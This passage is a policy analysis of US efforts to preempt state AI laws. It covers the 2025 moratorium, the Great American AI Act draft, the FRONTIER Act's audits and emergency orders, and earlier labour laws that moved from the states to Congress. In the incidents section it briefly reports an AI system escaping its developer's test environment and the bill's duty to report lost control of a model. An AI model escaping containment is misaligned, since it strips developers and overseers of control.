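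Some of the warnings were overstated. The committee doubted that Massachusetts could still enforce its ban on AI-generated revenge porn, but according to Alvarez, the House version exempted criminal laws. The concern applies better to the Senate version, which dropped that exemption and might have blocked a Utah law that treats AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material. Federal laws against discrimination and fraud would have stayed in force.

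The Obernolte-Trahan draft weakens the claim that Congress offers nothing in return. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), organizations that wanted Congress to reject the draft still acknowledged that it would strengthen federal standards, pay for worker training and require transparency from the largest developers. The state legislators therefore exaggerated when they complained that it had no federal framework at all.

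The draft Great American AI Act would remove more protections than it added. It would preempt state laws on developing any AI model, but its transparency duties would apply only to the largest developers. If the draft displaced California's law on training data, for example, a small company that trains an image generator might no longer have to disclose anything about its data. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no". In their May letter to Congress, the AFL-CIO and its allies had asked instead for minimum federal standards that states could exceed, partly because they expected any fixed set of federal rules to go out of date quickly.

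## The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule want Congress to set both minimum and maximum requirements, at least for how companies build AI models. They include President Trump, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the industry. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and had the backing of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House. Anthropic, however, has argued that any preemption should be narrow, with doubts resolved in the states' favor, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

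### Built once, sold everywhere

"AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told reporters in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so it can't easily run a separate safety process for each state. It therefore has to meet the strictest version of every state requirement at once, though no legislature voted for that combination and Congress voted for none of the requirements. By 2028 a large developer will have to hire an outside auditor under Illinois law, file details of its owners under New York law, and describe its training data under California law.

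This argument is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork, because if every developer follows the strictest state, it already faces something close to one rule. Differing laws cause more trouble when obeying one doesn't satisfy the others. For example, the three layoff notices require an employer to answer three different questions about the same job cuts. But the notice requirements are laws on using AI, and some supporters of preemption, including Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would leave most such laws in place.

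Small companies have a stronger case that state laws hurt them. Reading a new statute costs a firm of ten people about as much as it costs Microsoft, so each additional law favors the larger company. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, makes this argument on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". The argument is weak against the frontier laws, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against California's training-data law, which has no size threshold, and Illinois's notice rule, which applies to employers with as few as one worker.

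Supporters also overstate the number of laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, but most of those were bills that never passed. The laws that did pass cover subjects as different as election ads and health insurance, and no single company has to follow all of them.

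### China and compelled speech

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, warned of states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". If the American lead is only months long, a rule that delays a release by that much could erase it. None of the states' frontier laws delays a release, though California's vetoed SB 1047 might have. The argument is therefore stronger against laws that states could pass than against those they have passed.

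The constitutional argument is that some disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. It has been much less tolerant of other compelled statements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it sided with pregnancy centers that California had ordered to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. xAI makes a First Amendment argument in its suit against the training-data law, and Executive Order 14365 tells the Commerce Department to identify state disclosure laws that may violate the amendment.

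The frontier frameworks may be more open to a First Amendment challenge than the older law, because a list of datasets looks factual, while a developer's account of how its model might contribute to mass deaths is closer to opinion. But the argument doesn't support a national rule in particular, because the First Amendment also binds Congress, and a federal statute that required the same framework would face the same challenge.

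### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in their budget bill in May 2025. It covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) defines the last term to include any statistical or machine-learning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations materially influence or replace human judgment. That definition would cover credit scores and the hiring software that New York City makes employers audit.

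The bill spared some state laws, but its drafters joined the conditions with "and". In the House version, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), a law with no criminal penalty had to pass three tests:

- Its main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI or to simplify procedures for adopting it.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law treated comparable software the same way.
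- It charged no fee beyond a reasonable, cost-based one that applied equally to comparable software.

Read literally, this wording exempted an ordinary consumer protection law only if the law's main purpose was to promote AI. A court might have avoided that result by holding that such a law doesn't "regulate" AI, but states would have had to litigate the point.

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House had added the exemption for criminal laws and limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce".

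Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Byrd rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they are not mainly about the budget, and a ban on state AI laws plainly wasn't. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband and AI money would have to agree to what the bill now called a "temporary pause". The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

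The condition may have applied to far more than the $500 million in new money, which equaled about 1.2 percent of the existing $42.45 billion broadband program it would have joined. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that the government could cancel grants it had already promised and attach the AI condition when it awarded them again. The committee's Republicans said only the new money was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought a court would most likely read the text as Cantwell did. They also concluded that AI companies could probably have sued states directly to stop them from enforcing their AI laws, as airlines can under the 1978 airline statute.

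In the last weekend of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a version that cut the pause to five years and exempted general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, which matters to musicians in Blackburn's Tennessee. The exemption applied only if the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law and AI, where Arnold and Bullock work, warned that this phrase would cause more lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. The Institute for Law and AI's doubt seems justified. A law written to stop AI from cloning singers' voices burdens AI on purpose, and a judge would have had to decide whether that burden was undue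 or disproportionate.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

### Why it lost by 99 to 1

The vote is weaker evidence of senators' views on preemption than its margin suggests. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

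WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports Cruz's claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. The compromise might have survived, though probably not easily. Republicans held 53 seats, and Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If all 47 Democrats voted with them, an amendment to remove the moratorium had 51 votes. With Blackburn on Cruz's side, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

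Once she left, senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Republican leaders also needed nearly every vote for the tax bill, and a fight over AI could have endangered it. The bill passed hours later by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy.

The Republican opponents' reasons for rejecting the moratorium were compatible with a national rule. Some valued their own states' AI laws, and some disliked putting broadband grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. Alvarez, a critic of the moratorium, also attributes its defeat to the wording needed to fit the budget rules, rather than to near-unanimous opposition to blocking state AI laws. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected more fundamentally, arguing that states should be free to experiment.

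### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so it attracts measures that would struggle to pass on their own. President Trump supported the effort and wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

The defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, so supporters of preemption did not have to tie state AI laws to broadband money. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Democratic support, and the preemption proposal again came without agreed federal protections. The final bill, released in December, left preemption out. Days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in an attempt to act against state laws without Congress.

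### What the White House asked for in March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the administration returned to Congress with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asks for a statute preempting state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and replacing them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The proposal is much more selective than the moratorium. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, as well as control of zoning for data centers and of how their own agencies use AI.

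States could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "inherently interstate" and a matter of national security. They also could not unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. These limits would probably affect existing laws as follows.

| State law | Likely result | Reason |
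|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models | Void | They regulate development |
| California's training-data law | Void | It regulates development |
| Illinois's duty to tell workers about AI in hiring and firing | Uncertain | An employer that decides by hand owes no such notice |
| California's SB 947, on firing people because of software | Uncertain | A manager who relies on a personal impression needs no corroboration |
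| Illinois's ban on AI with a discriminatory effect | Probably safe | Older law already restricts such effects without AI |
| Texas's rule that state agencies must disclose their chatbots | Safe | It governs the state's own use of AI |

Whether the two uncertain laws survive would depend on how strictly "unduly" is read. Almost any rule written for AI treats a task differently when software does it, so a strict reading would void most of the new workplace laws, while a loose one would leave them in force.

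The recommendations include some federal duties in exchange. AI services that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Congress would also consider protecting people against unauthorized copies of their voice or likeness. The recommendations on frontier models are much more limited. National security agencies should have the expertise to understand these models and should plan for their risks in consultation with developers. The framework proposes no requirements for published safety documents, incident reports or audits, and it opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The White House was therefore still asking Congress to remove state duties on frontier models without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

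### What the states would get in return

That was also the main objection to the moratorium. Its supporters replied that they saw a pause as the first step and a federal law as the second. Linda Moore, who heads the industry association TechNet, backed the five-year version and promised to work with policymakers on national AI policy. After the vote, Chilson said that Congress still "has a job to do to establish a federal framework". Supporters also cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access while the industry was young.

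The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a poor precedent for the moratorium. It covered one well-defined activity, as Alvarez points out, whereas the moratorium covered most uses of software in decisions. Congress also kept extending the act's "temporary" ban and made it permanent in 2016. Pausing state laws first would weaken the pressure for a federal law, because companies would get relief from state rules without having to accept federal duties in exchange.

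Blackburn sank the moratorium, but she was willing to override state laws once Congress had something to put in their place, and her own bill shows what that trade might look like. She released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its recommendations. Jung describes it as preempting state laws that conflict with its provisions, a narrower approach than banning all state laws on the subject. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it broadly follows the administration's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. It would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

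Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell propose a less direct route in the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would establish the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, and the center would help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let federal agencies occupy the field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. That seems unlikely because the guidance would be voluntary, unlike federal nuclear safety rules.

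By September 2026, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would override state AI laws and create a much larger federal role. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes its terms, which Reuters had learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

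Those powers would go well beyond any existing state frontier law and would largely answer the complaint that the federal government offers nothing in return. They would also weaken the argument about competition with China, since a federal block could delay a model far longer than California's paperwork requirements do. But the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

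They also had little time. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterms and probably in the session after them (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A bill that overrides state laws would now need the support of Democratic leaders and probably President Trump's signature.

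## The case for a federal floor, and the bills that divide the field

A third group wants Congress to set national rules for building the most advanced AI models while the states keep regulating how people use AI. This position combines the stronger part of each side's case, that models built once for the whole country should face one set of rules and that state law should govern workplaces, which the states have long regulated.

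The hard question is whether state laws on building models, such as California's SB 53, would survive. Under a federal floor, they would. Texas and Massachusetts, which have no frontier law, would gain the federal protections, and Illinois could keep any audit rule stricter than the national one. Developers would still face more than one set of rules. The alternative is to divide the field by subject, so that only federal law governs how models are built and state law continues to govern everything else. States could then require nothing of a developer's safety documents beyond what federal law requires.

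The draft and the bill that Representative Lori Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte in the summer of 2026 divided the field. By November, Trahan favored a federal floor.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed after the announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. They released their draft on 4 June with the support of two more members from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois legislators had just passed SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* described the timing as probably not a coincidence.

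The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant everything a developer does before release, from choosing training objectives to deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A model meant any set of weights produced by machine learning, so the clause covered spam filters as well as frontier models.

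In return, the largest developers would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks and hire outside auditors twice a year. Those duties and the preemption would both have expired after three years. Because the frameworks were not due until a year after enactment, the federal rules would have applied for only two of the three years in which states gave up their own.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office presented the draft as raising leading state laws to national standards in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same objection. Haworth was right about the ceiling, but the claim that the states would get nothing in return ignored the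 audits. The draft also put Trahan at odds with House Democratic leaders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

On 23 July the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925. It keeps the June draft's core rules on frontier models but drops the parts on jobs (including the layoff notice), cybersecurity and research. It also narrows the preemption to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reports to governments. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on those subjects, and the preemption has no end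 date.

### What the bills took from the states

Both federal texts use the states' computing threshold and basic measure of catastrophe, and require the same two public documents, a safety framework and a report at release. DLA Piper noted that the June draft borrowed heavily from California, New York and Illinois. The July bill borrowed more, including New York's registration statement and Illinois's annual audit.

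| | The three state laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Revenue above $500 million last year | Same | Spending of at least $1 billion on AI, and revenue above $50 million, over three years |
| Who sets the framework's contents | The company, within listed subjects | The company, though Commerce may set standards | The company, above minimums that Commerce must set |
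| Incident report due | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights that hurts nobody | No report | Report | Report |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, every year | Every six months, by a licensed verifier | Every year, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest developers |
| Registration | New York and Illinois | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | All employees and contractors | None |
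| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency orders |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | Same, and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

The spending test changes which companies have the most duties. A laboratory with $200 million in annual revenue that spent $3 billion on AI over three years would be exempt from the states' main duties but not the federal ones. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $400 million on AI would have to meet the states' main duties but not the federal ones. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the test as a way to spare startups. Spending is probably a better guide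 to risk than sales, but a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would still be exempt from the main federal duties because of the $50 million revenue requirement.

The bill also addresses a weakness in California's law, under which a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could violate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year.

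#### Licensed verifiers

Illinois's auditors check whether a company has substantially followed its own framework. The FRONTIER Act closely copies that audit for large developers and adds a second check for very large ones, defined as those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. These developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

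"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This could be an easy test to pass. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so a model expected to bring $1 billion in benefits would pass. The bill doesn't define benefits, so a verifier might count the developer's own profits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier that had approved the model only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

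#### Incidents and emergency orders

The federal incident rule is stricter than any of the states'. The company in the earlier example discovered the theft of its model's weights on Monday 1 March. State law did not require it to report anything until a patient died, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell the Commerce Department by Thursday 4 March. A company would also have to report losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", referring to an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week. The bill would keep the reports confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to see them, and the public would get anonymized totals once a year.

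No state has anything like the bill's emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would run as follows:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice if the danger is too close to allow it.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
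- The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
- Only then can a court review the evidence, though a developer can bring a constitutional challenge sooner.

A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so a Secretary would have a good deal of room to stop a model for other reasons. But the bill makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

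### Four state laws under three proposals

The table applies each proposal to four state laws, two on developers and two on employers. The last column assumes a federal floor with a savings clause like the WARN Act's.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier models | Partly void for three years | Mostly void, if courts follow the sponsors | Survives |
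| California's AB 2013, on training data | Disputed | Survives | Survives |
| Illinois's HB 3773, on AI in hiring and firing | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| California's SB 947, on firing people because of software | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The June draft would have treated parts of SB 53 differently. The law's framework mostly concerns what a developer does before release, which the draft reserved to the federal government. But the draft spared state laws on what happens at or after release, so California could probably still have required reports of incidents involving released models. This difference may explain why accounts of the draft conflict. DLA Piper thought its wording could preempt all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not override Illinois's law.

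The July bill is clearer about which subjects it covers, but it bars only "new" obligations, and it is unclear what "new" means. If it means enacted after the federal law, SB 53 survives in full. If it means going beyond the federal duties, California could keep enforcing any requirements that match them, as states can under the federal meat inspection statute. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A judge might give that summary some weight but would start with the text. Deleting "new" would have removed the ambiguity. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive in any case, since it governs how a company treats its employees, not what the company discloses.

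The change from the June draft to the July bill matters a lot for AB 2013. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would preempt the law. That was less certain from the text, because AB 2013 applies when a company offers a system to Californians and the draft spared state laws on offering AI products. The July bill would preempt state rules on training disclosures only if the disclosures relate to catastrophic risk. The summary of copyrighted books and personal data that AB 2013 requires does not, so the law would stand and xAI would still have to win its lawsuit to block it.

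No version would displace the two workplace laws. They regulate decisions about workers and applicants, which happen after a tool is in use, and neither concerns catastrophic risk. An employer that trains its own hiring model would count as a developer, but its duty to notify applicants would come from using the model. The June draft would probably have displaced a state law that made vendors test hiring software for bias before selling it, because the draft treated evaluation before release as part of "development". The July bill would leave such a law in place.

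The narrower clause covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, and it stops states from requiring developers to get approval before a release. But it does not mention a plain ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, so a state could try to pass one, which the clause's sponsors may not have intended. The industry would then argue that the ban obstructs the federal emergency-order system, and the outcome would depend on how a court read Congress's purpose.

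### Objections to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act sets no start date for its preemption, which would therefore begin at enactment, before most of the federal system exists. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, this would be the calendar:

- **1 March 2027:** States can no longer enforce the rules that the bill displaces. Federal reports at release begin.
- **28 August 2027:** Deadline for the Commerce Department to open its incident-reporting channel and write its rules on frameworks and verifiers.
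- **1 March 2028:** Deadline for large developers to publish federal frameworks and hire their first auditors.
- **A year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client:** Very large developers must have hired one. There is no deadline for the license.

For up to six months, a developer might not have to report incidents to any state or federal regulator, although it would still have to alert the police within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin. If no suitable verifier applied, the check on the biggest developers would never start either. The bill's drafters evidently had doubts about the verifiers, because the bill orders yearly federal reports on whether enough of them exist and whether they are independent of the industry.

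Even some supporters object to the gap. One, in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to leave the state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Another supporter, who had worried about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Congress could easily close the gap with a sentence tying preemption to the start of the federal rules, and a developer already complying with SB 53 would probably lose nothing.

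The FRONTIER Act's lack of an end date is harder to judge. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to return to the subject, but it would also have ended the federal frameworks and audits. The FRONTIER Act makes both the duties and the preemption permanent. That is a good trade only if the Commerce Department keeps its rules up to date, because the states could not fill the gap if it neglected them. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the act.

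For preemption, the bill also defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, unless they only deploy it. This does little harm in most of the clause, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. California could therefore still require the maker of a small but dangerous biology model to publish a safety plan.

The incident-reporting part has no such limit. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure. A hospital that trains its own diagnostic model is a developer under the bill, so it could argue that the bill voids a state rule requiring hospitals to report AI errors that injure patients. The state would reply that the heading refers to "frontier AI" and that the bill protects state rules on using AI. The state would probably win, but replacing "AI model" with "frontier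 model" would avoid the lawsuit.

The bill would let any state attorney general, even in a state with no frontier law of its own, opt in, receive the reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But if the Justice Department sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and a binding settlement could end it. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

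### The sponsors and the companies

The sponsors' main reply is that developers need one standard. Trahan presented the bill as giving them "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted it with a patchwork of fifty state rules. Trahan's office also points to the state powers that the bill preserves, including civil rights and consumer protection laws on the use of AI, protections for children, and rules on the states' own AI. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but argued that the country needed one that could pass this Congress and get the president's signature.

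The companies most affected have already accepted much of what the July bill contains. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, the source of the bill's annual audit. Anthropic holds that preemption should be narrow, with doubts resolved in the states' favor. That view fits the bill's three subjects better than the June draft's ban on regulating development, but it fits the bill's wording on "new" obligations and incident reports less well. Microsoft and Meta had backed the much broader 2025 moratorium, which included no safety duties.

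### What a floor would change

Congress could turn the FRONTIER Act into a floor with a short amendment replacing its ban on new state obligations with a savings clause like the WARN Act's. The federal duties could stay as they are.

The cost to developers would be smaller than the word "patchwork" suggests, because the state laws already let compliance with federal law count toward their own requirements. Because this bill requires independent audits, complying with it could satisfy Illinois's whole act, and its incident report could replace California's and New York's. Developers would mainly still have to produce California's and New York's frameworks and release reports, which overlap heavily with the federal ones. The larger cost would come later, if a state passed a much stricter law.

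That possibility is both the reason to want a floor and the reason developers resist one. Under a floor, if Illinois found that audits miss most problems, it could strengthen them without waiting for Congress. Under the July bill, it would have to persuade the Under Secretary or Congress to do so. Even a floor might not protect every state law, as the car-safety ruling in *Geier* showed. A state ban on a model that federal verifiers had approved would be an obvious target for a preemption challenge.

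### After the November elections

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They would do so in a House that Democrats control. Trahan's move toward a floor brings her closer to the Democrats who opposed her in June, but it makes the president less likely to sign the bill. The White House asked in March for a law that bars states from regulating AI development at all, and a floor would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force. The July version would come closer to what the president wants, but it would need the votes of Democrats whose own states' laws it would override.

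## Workplace laws that began in the states and became federal minimums

Defenders of state AI laws often argue that Congress has copied the states before, and labor law is their best evidence. States set minimum wages, banned lie detector tests at work and protected the jobs of new parents before Congress did, and the federal laws let states keep stricter rules. The WARN Act followed the same pattern, 17 years after Maine's first law on plant closings.

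| Subject | First state law | States with laws before Congress acted | Federal law | Gap | What Congress took | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Massachusetts, 1912 | 15 within about a decade | Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 26 years | A legal minimum, extended to men | Survive |
| Fair employment | New York, 1945 | About two dozen | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, 1964 | 19 years | The ban and a commission to hear complaints | Survive |
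| Lie detectors | Massachusetts, 1959 | 22 that barred compulsory tests | Employee Polygraph Protection Act, 1988 | 29 years | The ban, with more exceptions | Survive |
| Family leave | Massachusetts, 1972, for mothers only | About a dozen covering private employers | Family and Medical Leave Act, 1993 | 21 years | Unpaid leave with the job held open | Survive |

Every case in the table ended in a federal law, so the table cannot show how often state laws lead to one. State workers' compensation laws, for example, have never led to a general federal law for private employers, although Wisconsin passed the first lasting one in 1911 and every state had one by 1948. The order of events also does not prove that the states caused Congress to act, since the same unions and reformers often lobbied both.

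In these five cases, the federal law came 17 to 29 years after the first state law. If Illinois's 2019 law on AI video interviews began a similar sequence, the federal law would come between 2036 and 2048. Five cases are too few for a forecast, but none of them suggests that Congress will quickly adopt what the states have tried.

### The minimum wage

Massachusetts passed the first minimum wage law in the country in 1912. Governor Eugene Foss signed it on 4 June, after getting the legislature to remove criminal penalties for employers who underpaid, according to the political blog Blue Mass Group's *Happy 100th Birthday Minimum Wage* (2012). That left the law with almost no penalty. A commission recommended a minimum for each industry and published the names of employers who paid less. The law covered only women and minors, according to EBSCO's *Massachusetts Adopts the First Minimum Wage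 Law in the United States*.

Like the 1912 Massachusetts minimum wage law, New York City's law on hiring software relies on publicity. An employer must publish a poor impact ratio but owes no fine for having one. HistoryNet concludes that the 1912 law had little effect. Massachusetts later added stronger remedies, but a section heading in its current minimum wage law, *Chapter 151*, still includes "publication of names".

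Fourteen other states and the District of Columbia passed minimum wage laws over the next decade. Most of the early laws set up boards to fix a minimum for women based on the cost of living, according to Thies in *The First Minimum Wage Laws*. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the Supreme Court struck down the District's law for interfering with the freedom of employers and workers to make their own contracts, which put every compulsory state minimum in doubt. The Court reversed itself in 1937, upholding a Washington State law by five votes to four, and Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act a year later. Much of the 26-year gap between the first state law and the federal one therefore reflects what judges would allow, so it is weak evidence of how long Congress needs to learn from the states.

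Congress kept the idea of a legal minimum wage but dropped most of the Massachusetts method. The 1938 act set a rate of 25 cents an hour for men as well as women, and an employer who paid less owed the difference plus an equal amount in damages. Congress did borrow from the state boards by letting committees for each industry recommend higher rates, up to 40 cents.

The act also left higher state minimums in force, and states now rely heavily on that provision. Congress last voted to raise the federal rate in 2007, in steps that reached $7.25 in 2009. Illinois and Massachusetts require $15, while Texas still uses the federal rate. A federal minimum protects workers in states that don't set a higher one, but it can fall far behind state rates if Congress doesn't raise it.

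### Fair employment

New York's Ives-Quinn Act of 1945 was the first state law with real enforcement against discrimination in private employment. The idea came partly from the federal government, where President Roosevelt had set up a wartime committee on fair employment in 1941. Congress let that committee expire in 1946. New York's law created a permanent commission that could investigate complaints, try to settle them and, if that failed, order the employer to stop discriminating.

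Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 copied the ban and created a weaker agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It could investigate and mediate but, unlike New York's agency, could not issue orders, and it could not sue private employers until 1972. Title VII also requires a worker in a state with its own fair employment law to take a complaint to the state agency and generally give it 60 days before filing a federal charge.

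Title VII overrides state law only where the state requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. Illinois could therefore add its AI rules to its Human Rights Act without conflicting with Title VII, and apply them to employers too small for Title VII to cover.

By 1964, 98 percent of Black Americans outside the South lived in states with anti-discrimination laws, but they made up only 40 percent of all Black Americans, according to William Collins's *The Labor Market Impact of State-Level Anti-Discrimination Laws, 1940–1960* (2003). Nearly all the rest lived in the South, where state laws covered almost no Black workers.

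Collins also tried to measure whether the laws worked by comparing how the gaps between Black and white workers in income, unemployment and kind of job changed in states that had passed laws and in states that had not. Laws from the 1940s appear to have had larger effects than those from the 1950s, and Collins found smaller effects for Black men than for Black women.

States did not adopt these laws at random, which complicates the comparison. *The Political Economy of Race and the Adoption of Fair Employment Laws* (Collins, 2001) found that states outside the South tended to act earlier if they had more union members, Jews, Catholics and NAACP members. It also found some evidence that a state was more likely to act if its neighbors had. The early laws may therefore look more effective than they were, partly because they passed in places where employers were already changing. The laws spread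 from state to state until they reached the South, where politics were most hostile to them, and only Congress could extend them further.

### Lie detectors

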